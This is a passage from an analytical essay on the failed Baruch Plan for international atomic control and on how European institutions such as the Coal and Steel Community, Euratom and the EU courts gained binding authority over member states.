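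The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations and giving it to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. The Authority would run every uranium and thorium mine, build and operate the large reactors and separation plants, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do other research, make radioactive tracers for medicine and run some power stations under licence. As Barnard and colleagues put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If geologists found an unlisted uranium mine in Siberia, the mine itself would be the violation, and they would not have to find out where the ore was going.

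The plan had technical weaknesses. The licensed power stations depended on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with other isotopes to make it unusable in bombs. Scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and it never became a dependable safeguard. The plan also assumed that useful uranium deposits were few enough to control, but prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

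The consultants wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread among countries. All the big plants then operating were American, so other governments had to trust the United States or build their own in secret. The Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it and would keep at most a token guard. Knowing that rivals had similar plants would instead deter a government from seizing those on its own soil. Barnard and colleagues thought it would take at least a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give other countries time to respond.

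This was a sensible precaution, because the institution might have collapsed and the precaution was meant to make that survivable. But it would also have put plants capable of making bomb material in several countries that had none.

### Three plans

President Truman appointed Baruch to represent the United States on the Commission largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. After mining executives lobbied him against international ownership of mines, he replaced ownership with a vaguer "dominion" that left room for private companies. He also added punishments for violations. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants unanimously opposed the punishments, because they saw the plan as a warning system that would give other countries time to act, and thought nobody could guarantee more than that.

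In *The Baruch Plan*, the speech that launched the plan on 14 June, Baruch (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no veto should protect them. He also suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that covered the weapons but not the industry.

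| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | The Authority has "dominion", and national or private mining can continue under its control | Countries keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce | Countries keep them |
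| Inspection | Mostly of raw materials, with a possible appeal to an international court for access to suspect sites | Free entry and exit for the Authority's staff | Left to a committee; in 1947 Moscow offered periodic visits to declared sites |
| Veto | Not discussed | No veto on punishing violators | The Security Council veto stays |
| Punishment | None specified; other countries decide how to respond | Penalties for crimes listed in the treaty | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
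| Order of stages | Raw materials, then plants, then explosives | The same, with the steps fixed in a charter | Ban and destroy the bombs, then arrange controls |
| Existing bombs | Fate and date left open | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

Gromyko's plan was at level 4, since each state would make a promise and police itself. The other two plans were much higher. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report went further than Baruch on ownership, and Baruch went further on enforcement. Baruch was also a little more definite about the bombs. Acheson had said only, in his covering letter, that the United States would have to stop making them at some point, which the plan did not specify.

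### Who had to move first

Control in stages sounds fair, but each stage cost the two sides different things. On the American timetable the exchange would have gone roughly like this:

| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation | Some theoretical knowledge, enough for others to judge the proposals | Nothing yet |
| Raw materials | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge, and control of its uranium supplies | Secrecy about its uranium and thorium, and control of them |
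| Industrial production | Its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the know-how to run them | The right to build such plants for itself |
| Explosives | Its bomb laboratory, its bomb-making and its bombs | Any remaining chance of making a bomb lawfully |

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained to the president in July 1946 that Moscow had only "two cards which she can use in negotiating with us": American ignorance of how far Soviet atomic research had progressed and of how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. The plan asked Moscow to disclose both pieces of information, after which Washington would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop the process early having given up very little.

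This problem came from the consultants' report rather than from Baruch. The report made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and a condition of all further progress. The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, because they thought it bad tactics to put distrust of other countries into the text, but Acheson's committee made them include the stages.

The committee had reasons for wanting the United States to give up the bomb in stages. The country was sending its army home, and Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime scientific research, argued that giving up the bomb all at once would leave the much larger Soviet army with the advantage. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that the rest of the world could not arm.

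Each side misjudged the other's nuclear capability. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs when the United States had about seven, and the Soviet Union was still struggling to build its first experimental reactor. Neither government could safely correct the other's mistake, because an accurate American count would have encouraged Soviet planners and an accurate Soviet survey would have shown Washington that it had time to wait.

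The Soviet Union's concessions would also have been harder to reverse than the United States'. If the agreement broke down, the United States could have resumed making bombs, since its plants would still be on its soil and its engineers would still know how to run them. But once American officers knew where Soviet mines and laboratories were, the Soviet Union could not have taken that information back. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would destroy its bombs within three months in return for a promise, and the two sides would discuss how to verify it only afterwards. Soviet negotiators admitted that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on verification.

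### The argument over the veto

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, and several Americans thought he was wasting his effort. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and no one would wait for a vote. Wallace added that a violation would leave the other signatories free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, which a Soviet veto in the Security Council could not have prevented.

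Baruch argued against the veto on the grounds that there would be no time for debate. He thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb in twelve months, or less if it had prepared secretly. But removing the veto would have shortened only the debate in the Council. Governments would still have had to decide whether to fight, and a majority vote could not make that decision for them. The veto might have mattered more if a minor Soviet ally had broken the rules and other governments had hesitated to act without UN approval.

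The Soviet Union had understandable reasons to keep its veto. The United States and friendly countries had a comfortable majority in the UN, and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, warned in 1946 that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. The United States had insisted on a veto of its own when it helped to design the UN the year before, partly because Congress would not let other countries order American troops into action. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up the same protection on atomic matters.

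The Americans may also have missed a chance to separate the question of the veto from that of the inspectorate's powers. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could decide some matters by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official involved in the early negotiations, who thought that exploring this phrase would have moved the discussion from the veto to the inspectorate's powers, a much less sensitive subject. The Americans kept their original position. In today's terms, the Soviet Union was offering a small amount of pooling in a body with little delegated power.

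### How much access is enough

The disputes over stages and vetoes were partly matters of bargaining. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe an obstacle that better bargaining might not remove, which they take from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An inspected country has to reveal enough to show that it is not cheating, but what it reveals can also help a rival attack it.

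The trade-off can be written in symbols. Let *a* be the access that inspectors have to a country, from 0 (none) to 1 (anywhere, at any time). Let *m* be the least access that would reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Let *M* be the most access the country will tolerate before it decides that the inspectors are a greater danger than having no agreement. An agreement needs some level of access that meets both conditions:

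*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *M*

Such a level exists only if *m* ≤ *M*, and this has to hold for every country whose compliance the others must check. Suppose the United States needed access of at least 0.7 to feel safe and the Soviet Union would tolerate at most 0.2. A compromise at 0.45 would satisfy neither, because the Americans would still fear a hidden bomb and the Soviets would feel exposed.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report can be read as an attempt to lower *m*. If all uranium mining by governments is illegal, an outsider needs to see less to detect a violation. But it proposed to do this by putting foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines and factories, which would itself have given outsiders a great deal of access. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in the internal life of states.

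The limits also move as countries disarm. A list of Soviet atomic sites was more dangerous to Moscow while the United States had bombs to use against them, and Moscow had reason to worry. Generals such as Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Destroying the American bombs first would therefore have raised *M*, but it would also have raised *m*, because a country gains more by cheating when its rival has disarmed. The Americans would not destroy their bombs until they had enough access to be confident of Soviet compliance, and the Soviets would not grant that access until the bombs were gone.

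The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. By then satellites could count launchers without anyone's permission, and hidden warheads mattered less because the arsenals were so large. Both *m* and the political difficulty of meeting it were much lower. But the treaty left thousands of weapons in place and put no international body above either government.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

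On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but the Commission had twelve members and the Council only eleven. The Commission could only make recommendations, and its report went the next day to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

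Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote. The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission approved a second, more detailed report that September, with the Soviet Union voting against it. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with four abstentions, but the endorsement was not binding.

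Soviet documents make it hard to argue that Moscow misunderstood the offer. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946) gave the Foreign Ministry the full text of the conclusions that Baruch had submitted on 5 December. The text arrived about two weeks before the vote and included free entry for inspectors, an Authority whose decisions would guide national bodies, and a promise by the permanent members not to use the veto to shield a violator.

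The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, summarizes cables that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov sent to Stalin that autumn. In October Molotov was preparing a UN speech calling for general arms reductions and a ban on the military use of atomic energy. In November he proposed adding an institution for international control, to be created through the Security Council. This was at least some movement, though the veto would have applied to whatever the Council set up. In the archive's assessment, Stalin and Molotov followed the issue closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

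The Soviets also had a domestic audience in mind. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that Soviet newspapers had quoted most of Gromyko's June speech and noted that six governments backed the American proposals, but had not yet described what was in them.

The Americans were not much more sincere by then. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. Neither country slowed its programme while the talks went on, as one would expect if the sceptics' explanation is right.

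The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners, some of whom had expected to keep the monopoly until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had compared the two countries' industries to an automobile and an oxcart. This confidence had made a weak offer look safe, because there seemed to be plenty of time to improve it. Had the American government known how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb, it might have given up more to stop the race, or it might have listened to the generals who wanted to bomb the Soviet plants. The General Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November 1949.

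### Could it have gone differently?

The record gives little support to the view that the plan failed because of what Baruch added to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In July 1946 Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that Moscow could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He objected to Baruch's provision on the veto, but also to international ownership and inspection, which were already in the report. The Soviet government would not let foreigners inspect its mines, so it was unlikely to let them run the mines.

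A more useful change would have been for the United States to stop making bombs on the day the survey of raw materials began. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, had asked why the plan let the Americans go on making them for most of the transition. A halt would have met that objection, and the United States would have given up relatively little while the two sides were still far apart in capability. No one offered a halt, but it probably would not have been enough, since Stalin's opposition to foreign missions on Soviet territory had as much to do with his own hold on power as with American bombs.

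American officials spent months on what would work technically and very little time on what Moscow might accept. When Baruch took over, Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to keep working under him, and he filled his delegation mostly with bankers. Wu reports an argument that recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence might have made Moscow more flexible on inspectors. That would have been terrible for the Poles and Czechs, and the Soviet Union was gaining control of the region anyway.

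More patient negotiators could perhaps have reached a smaller agreement, such as the periodic visits to declared sites that Moscow offered in 1947. The International Atomic Energy Agency later began with a similar system. The 1947 offer would not have stopped the Soviet bomb, because it did almost nothing about undeclared sites.

**A smaller first task.** The functionalist's best candidate for a smaller first task is the exchange of scientific information, which both governments said they wanted and for which Gromyko had proposed a committee. But the knowledge needed for atomic power was largely the knowledge needed for bombs, so an exchange meant to build trust already required a good deal of it. In July 1946 Congress prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Stalin treated scientific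 exchange as a way to extract secrets.

Haas's mechanism also largely lacked the supportive interest groups it needed. The American mining companies organised to weaken the proposed Authority, and the Soviet Union had no independent companies or unions that could have lobbied for it. The functionalists can fairly say that nobody tried their method in 1946, but they have more difficulty showing where it could have started.

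Of all the alternatives, an earlier approach to Stalin is the one the known evidence does least to rule out, mainly because it would have come before positions hardened. Bohr advised it when the Soviet programme was still small, and historians date Stalin's full commitment to the bomb to August 1945. An open approach before Hiroshima might have reduced the impression that the Americans meant to use the bomb as a threat. Truman had an opportunity at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, but avoided telling Stalin clearly what the United States had. However, Bohr had not worked out how control would operate, and any scheme would still have faced the problem of access to a closed country.

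Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each probably enough to make the plan fail. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it, but much larger changes might have. Stalin could have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the United States and the Soviet Union could have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. The two countries could also have been roughly equal in both conventional and atomic arms, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

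This favours the sceptics, but a strict realist would not have expected a country with a nuclear monopoly to make the offer at all. Some of those behind the offer, including Lilienthal and Oppenheimer, believed in it, and the government adopted a version of their plan within months. The support was shallow, and Baruch's circle abandoned the idea once Moscow turned down their terms. Even so, frightened officials took seriously a scheme they would have dismissed two years earlier.

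Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have produced a different result, and they advise learning more from the decisions along the way than from the outcome. They had far less evidence about the Soviet side than about the American one. The claim that Soviet objections went well beyond Baruch's additions is fairly secure, because Gromyko stated them publicly and repeatedly. The claim that no Soviet government would have accepted any form of control is much less secure, because it depends heavily on what historians have been able to learn about Stalin.

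## How European institutions gained binding authority

On 9 May 1950, less than four years after Baruch presented his plan, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman made a much narrower proposal that succeeded. He suggested placing French and German coal and steel production under one High Authority, which other countries could join. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* reproduces his full text, in which he called for action on "one limited but decisive point" and described the plan as a first step towards a European federation.

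The European Union grew out of that proposal. Its laws now override national ones, and a central bank in Frankfurt sets interest rates for 21 countries. Europe is therefore the functionalists' best case, and probably the best evidence that states can come to accept decisions they voted against. But the order of events doesn't show that the early steps caused the later ones. Governments might have built a common market and a common currency for their own reasons, even if they had never pooled coal.

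### Coal and steel

An international authority supervised the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, but by 1949 the United States clearly intended to restore a sovereign West Germany, and France was about to lose its control over German industry. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) explains Schuman's plan as a way to avoid leaving that industry under German control alone. The French also wanted German coal for their own steelworks. West Germany gained equal treatment, since the new rules would bind French firms too. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined France and West Germany. Britain, which mined about as much coal as the six members together, stayed out.

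The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) gave the High Authority nine members, who decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. Only some of their decisions needed approval from a Council of national ministers.

| What the High Authority could do | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Tax coal and steel production | 1 per cent of average value, unless two-thirds of the Council allowed more |
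| Fine firms that formed cartels | Usually up to twice their turnover in the products concerned |
| Approve or refuse mergers | Firms could appeal to the Community's Court |
| Set maximum prices | It had to consult the Council but did not need its consent |
| Set production quotas in a "manifest crisis" | It needed the Council's consent |
| Penalise a government that broke the treaty | It needed two-thirds of the Council, and could only withhold money or let other members retaliate |

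The Authority could charge a steelworks up to 500,000 francs a year on output worth 50 million francs, and no national parliament voted on the sum. If a firm refused to pay a fine, its own government had to enforce the order and could check only that the document was genuine. The treaty did not change who owned the mines and mills.

The Community was therefore at level 6 of the six-level scale from the day it opened, without first being a forum or a set of voluntary standards. Six governments wrote its powers into a founding treaty, along with a court and an assembly, much as blueprints recommend. But they did so for only two industries, which is closer to Mitrany's approach.

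In practice the Authority rarely prevailed when governments disagreed. Alter and Steinberg call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". France kept controlling steel prices in breach of the treaty, Italy subsidised its steelmakers beyond the agreed period, and Germany was slow to break up its industrial giants. In 1954 the Authority admitted that most firms were ignoring the prices they had published, and it allowed them to deviate by up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian objectors challenged this concession in the Court, which struck it down.

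The most important test came in 1959, when unsold coal was piling up and Belgian mines were in serious trouble. The Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis so it could impose quotas. According to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*, the French hinted that they might disobey because producing less to help Belgium would mean "exporting unemployment into France". The Germans feared a move towards a centrally controlled economy, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*.

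On 14 May, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the plan, while France, Germany and Italy voted against. Under the treaty, the Authority would win a tie if it had the support of two countries that each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel, but France and Germany had both voted no. Laybourn (1959) noted in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, a report for Le Monde, that the plan could have passed if only one of the two had opposed it. The French minister, Jeanneney, said that a supranational authority had no business restricting the output of individual firms, although France had ratified a treaty that allowed this.

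Governments finally declared a manifest crisis in steel in 1981, after several years of expensive national rescues had failed. Compulsory quotas then covered about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg think it helped that ministers could blame officials in Brussels for the closures. The treaty's 2002 expiry date also helped, because governments could grant unusual powers without fearing that they would last. The experience did not make firms or governments want more integration, and the Community ended on schedule.

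### The European army

In October 1950, while diplomats were still negotiating the coal and steel treaty, the French prime minister René Pleven proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. North Korea had invaded the South that June, and Washington wanted West Germans to help defend Europe. Pleven hoped to let them do so without recreating a German army. The six countries signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952.

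Much of the reason for the EDC treaty had gone by the time the French parliament voted on it. The historian Mourlon-Druol notes that Stalin had died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July. Elections had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed the plan. West Germany had also negotiated away the clauses that discriminated against it, and those clauses had made the plan attractive in Paris. Deschamps (1997) recounts in *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* that American pressure to ratify annoyed the deputies and that many disliked joining a military union without Britain. Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister, told them that the Community would mean "the end of France", according to *Final Vote*, a press report of the debate in Papers Past. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly shelved the treaty by 319 votes to 264. Every other signatory except Italy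 had already ratified it.

West Germany rearmed anyway, as a member of NATO from May 1955, and gained more independence than the treaty would have given it. American protection thus affected European integration by making it safer for France to let German steel recover and by making a common army unnecessary.

The defence plan is an imperfect test of spillover, since Pleven proposed it before the coal and steel treaty existed. It does show that governments could consider pooling their armies when they were frightened enough, and that they became less willing as their fear faded.

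### A market and an atomic agency

The High Authority wanted to extend its work to transport and other kinds of energy. This resembled Haas's functional spillover, since freight rates and rival fuels affect the price of coal. But the foreign ministers who met at Messina in June 1955 also took up a Dutch plan for a general common market. Johan Willem Beyen, the Dutch foreign minister, had promoted the idea since 1952 because the Dutch economy depended on trade. The Treaties of Rome, signed in March 1957, created the European Economic Community (EEC) for trade and Euratom for nuclear energy.

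The EEC had weaker powers over governments than the Coal and Steel Community, which suggests that success in coal and steel had not made governments want stronger institutions. The EEC's Commission could take a government to court, but the judges could only declare that it had failed to meet its obligations and could not penalize it. Alter and Steinberg conclude that governments wanted less supranational authority than they had accepted in 1951. The negotiators still drew on the coal and steel experience, using the 1951 treaty as a model and basing the new one on a report that Pierre Uri, a High Authority official, helped write.

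Euratom's treaty makes special fissile materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community, but this ownership is more limited than under Baruch's scheme. Whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, and the Community's ownership amounts largely to credits and debits in an account. The Community also owns only materials that are subject to safeguards. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), those safeguards may not extend to material that a state is processing for defence or keeping in a military establishment, so the Community owns plutonium at French power stations but not in French weapons.

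Jean Monnet, who had drafted Schuman's plan, wanted Euratom's members to give up nuclear weapons. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, dropped that condition in July 1956 to get the treaty through his parliament, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. France later bypassed Euratom's rules on buying nuclear fuel, and the Court ruled against it in 1971. Private companies have been less able to resist Euratom's authority. In 1990 the Commission placed a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months because it had breached the safeguards. Euratom therefore has level 6 authority over civilian plants but none over weapons.

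### Two lawsuits

The EEC's largest gain in authority came from a dispute over an import duty. In September 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported ureaformaldehyde, a chemical used in glue, from West Germany. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 per cent because a new tariff list had moved the chemical into a more heavily taxed category. The company replied that the duty had been 3 per cent when the EEC Treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. Article 12 of the treaty forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods.

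Under ordinary international law the importer could do little, because a treaty creates obligations between states. Another government or the Commission could have sued the Netherlands. A Dutch tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether the company could rely on Article 12 itself. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that it could not, and the Court's legal adviser agreed. The Court ruled in *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) that it could, because a common market directly concerns the people who trade in it and Article 12 was a plain prohibition that needed no further legislation. Article 12 therefore gave individuals rights that national courts had to protect, which lawyers call "direct effect".

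The judges left the Dutch tribunal to decide whether the duty was legal. They told it to compare the new rate with the one customs officers had actually charged on 1 January 1958, and to count a higher duty as an increase even if it resulted from a change of category. The Dutch government claimed that its officers had taxed the chemical as glue, at 10 per cent. If that was true, the new rate of 8 per cent was a reduction and the company would lose. The Commission supported the company on the principle but thought the government was right about the rate. Governments probably found it easier to accept a sweeping principle in a case that one of them might still win.

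Direct effect gives people little protection if a parliament can override their rights with a later law. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, owned shares in an electricity company that Italy nationalised in 1962, and he refused to pay a bill from ENEL, the new state company. The bill was for 1,925 lire, according to the legal adviser's opinion on Lexploria, a legal database. *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) recounts that a colleague who wanted Community law to prevail had encouraged and represented him. In the first case, the Italian Constitutional Court held that a later Italian law overrides an earlier Community one. When another bill arrived, Costa sued again, and this time the judge also asked the European Court for a ruling.

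In *Costa v ENEL* (Case 6/64, 1964), the European Court of Justice ruled that member states had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights". A later national law could not override the treaty, because otherwise any state could exempt itself from a rule by passing a law against it. This principle is called primacy. Most of the treaty articles that Costa cited gave him no rights.

Both cases reached Luxembourg through a procedure that lets national courts refer questions to the European court. Alter and Steinberg describe the procedure as a wholesale transfer from the coal and steel treaty, and it is the clearest link between the first Community and the later ones. But the 1951 version only let national courts ask whether acts of the High Authority or the Council were valid. Both cases depended on a power, added in 1957, to ask what the treaty meant.

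The rulings made national judges responsible for enforcement. A government can ignore a court in Luxembourg with fairly little consequence, but defying its own courts is much more serious. National judges took time to accept the role. Italy's Constitutional Court agreed only in 1984 that ordinary judges could set aside Italian laws that conflicted with Community law, and France's highest administrative court followed in 1989. Germany's Constitutional Court has never accepted the primacy of European law without conditions, and in 2020 it ruled that both the European Court of Justice and the European Central Bank had exceeded their powers.

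### Losing the veto

Governments could still block measures they opposed while the Council decided by unanimity. The EEC Treaty extended majority voting to more subjects from January 1966. In 1965 the Commission also proposed giving the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more control over it. President Charles de Gaulle objected, and that summer French ministers stopped attending the Council, which became known as the empty-chair crisis. The six governments settled the dispute in Luxembourg the following January. France insisted that when a country's very important interests were at stake, talks had to continue until everyone agreed. The other five recorded their disagreement. The Luxembourg text changed no law, but ministers seldom voted for most of the next twenty years.

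The Single European Act, which took effect in July 1987, brought back majority voting. It covered most of the laws needed to complete a single market by the end of 1992, but not those on taxes, the free movement of people or workers' rights. A law needed 54 of the Council's 76 votes, so blocking one took 23. France and Germany had ten votes each and could not block a law even together. Margaret Thatcher, who disliked supranational institutions, accepted the change because other governments were using their vetoes to keep markets closed to British firms.

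The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 went further and created a European Central Bank, which decides by majority and takes no instructions from governments. In September 2012 its council agreed to buy the bonds of struggling countries if necessary. The head of Germany's central bank cast the only vote against, and Germany, the largest economy in the currency union, had to accept the result. The German government itself tolerated the plan, so this is an imperfect example of a strong state bound against its will. Since 2014 the Bank has also directly supervised the largest banks, which it can fine, so it is at level 6.

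The most comprehensive design, the Constitutional Treaty, did worst. A convention led by former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing drafted it, and governments signed it in 2004, but about 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected it in 2005.

Governments put most of the constitution's substance into the Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009. The treaty kept the voting rule, under which most laws pass if 55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the population, support them. It also kept the binding charter of rights, a long-term president for the leaders' summits and a single head of foreign policy. Governments dropped the word "constitution", the articles on the flag and anthem and the title of foreign minister. They also moved the statement of the primacy of EU law from an article to a declaration attached to the treaty. Primacy still rests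 on the Court's rulings, as EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* explains. Only Ireland held a referendum on Lisbon, and its voters rejected the treaty in 2008 before approving it in 2009.

Supporters of blueprints can fairly say that most of the design survived, but it did so because governments recast it as amendments to existing treaties and mostly avoided referendums. The Lisbon Treaty also gave members an explicit right to leave, under which Britain left in 2020.

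### Which explanations fit

Haas expected firms and unions to turn to the new authority and then ask for it to have more power. The German evidence is mixed. Kriesberg (1960), in *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan*, found that business and union leaders generally accepted the plan at first, in the sense that they expected the government to get it ratified. His study also suggests that an institution can earn support by influencing people's daily work, which is closer to what Haas had in mind.

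The strongest evidence for functional spillover is the euro. In 1988 governments agreed to let capital move freely, and the Italian economist Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa pointed out that free trade, free movement of capital, fixed exchange rates and independent national monetary policies could not last together. A common currency was one solution. But Britain, Denmark and Sweden belonged to the same single market and kept their own currencies, so the pressure the market created did not make a common currency inevitable.

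De Gaulle's boycott led Haas to concede, in a preface to the 1968 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, that he had underestimated nationalism and the influence of a leader with aims beyond economic gain. By 1975 he was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent. He may have conceded too much, because an organised interest did defend the Community against its own government, as he had predicted. France's main farmers' union, worried about its members' European subsidies, urged them not to vote for de Gaulle in the December 1965 presidential election, and he failed to win in the first round. But the union could not make de Gaulle accept majority voting.

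In *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann argued that governments will integrate where they can count gains and losses, but not where their security or standing is at stake. A government can trade a steel tariff for a wheat tariff, but it won't accept a weaker army in return for cheaper grain. Hoffmann's argument fits the defence vote of 1954, Euratom's military exemption and the empty-chair crisis, but it fits the euro badly, since few powers matter more to a state than control of its money.

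Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) treats the major treaties as bargains between governments that mostly pursued the commercial interests of their own producers. In his account, governments gave power to common institutions so that each could trust the others to keep the bargain. The Single European Act fits this account well, because by the mid-1980s the French, German and British governments all wanted a freer market. The account does not fit the Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964, since three of the six governments had argued against direct effect. Moravcsik conceded in 1993 that the Court had gone beyond what most governments foresaw or wanted.

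Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli, in *Europe Before the Court* (1993), found that those rulings followed the process Haas had described. Companies could use them to challenge national rules, and lawyers gained business. Junior judges gained the power to set aside a statute, which most had never had. All of them had selfish reasons to send more cases to Luxembourg. Governments that disliked the results could change the treaty only by unanimity, so a single satisfied member could protect a ruling. This explains how promises between states became rights against them without a new treaty. It explains little about foreign policy and defence, where governments have largely kept the Court out.

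Sebastian Rosato gives the realist account in *Europe United* (2011). He argues that France and West Germany combined their economies because they could not balance the Soviet Union separately, and shared control because neither would let the other lead. This would explain why integration began in 1950 and why two recent enemies were willing to concede so much. It explains the euro less well. Governments began planning the euro in 1988 and signed the Maastricht Treaty six weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Rosato expected the Community to weaken without the Soviet threat. Britain has since left, but the euro area has grown from its original 11 members to 21.

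Public opinion hardly figures in most of these accounts. Hooghe and Marks argued in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that it mattered little until the early 1990s, because voters left what seemed a technical business to governments and interest groups. Once European questions touched national identity and reached elections and referendums, public resistance limited integration. The votes of 2005 and the British vote to leave in 2016 fit this argument. The transfer of bank supervision in 2014 fits less well, since it happened while parties hostile to the EU were growing. Governments made the transfer without amending the treaties, and so without referendums.

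Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier explain how European institutions gained authority in *Failing Forward?* (2016). Governments with different interests agree on the minimum that all will accept, which leaves the institution incomplete. The gap causes a crisis, and they fix just enough to end it. The euro began with neither a common bank supervisor nor a rescue fund, and gained both after its debt crisis. The coal crisis of 1959 also showed that a European institution was inadequate, but governments dealt with the problem nationally. They probably responded differently because retreat would have done more harm in the euro crisis. A country could manage its own coal surplus, while leaving the euro might have destroyed its banks.

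On this evidence, small steps explain some of the growth of Europe's authority, but not its origin. Cooperation on coal and steel did not create the wish for a common market or persuade governments to hand over more power in 1957. Earlier steps had the most effect when they let people other than governments enforce the rules, as the doctrine of direct effect did, or made going back very expensive, as the euro did.

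### What Europe had in its favour

American troops guarded Western Europe while its governments experimented, and the Soviet threat gave those governments a reason to stay on good terms. The effects of these two conditions are hard to separate because both were present for forty years. The defence plan provides some evidence of the threat's separate effect, since the French parliament lost interest in the plan when the threat eased, while American protection continued.

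The members were also similar democracies. Spain asked for a form of membership in 1962 but joined only in 1986, after its dictatorship ended. The Community froze part of its agreement with Greece after officers seized power there in 1967, and admitted Greece in 1981, after democracy returned.

National courts mattered just as much, because the EU has no police force to compel governments to obey. When Poland's government took control of much of its judiciary after 2015, some judges who applied EU law faced disciplinary proceedings. The European Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day in 2021. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds Poland was due. That worked because Poland received far more from the EU budget than it paid in, so the same method would have less force against Germany.

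None of the six founders was a superpower. The United States encouraged the project and protected it, but never submitted to its rules.

Defence, the field closest to the strategic uses of AI, has integrated least. Governments still decide foreign policy mainly by unanimity. In September 2026 eleven of them, including France and Germany, asked to end the veto, as Tuhina reported in *Francuska i Nemačka među 11 članica EU koje traže ukidanje prava veta* for Radio Free Europe. In EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026), the editor defended a government's right to refuse a common position it thinks contrary to its vital interests. Abolishing the veto would require every member's consent, and the treaty's simplified procedure for moving to majority voting excludes military decisions.

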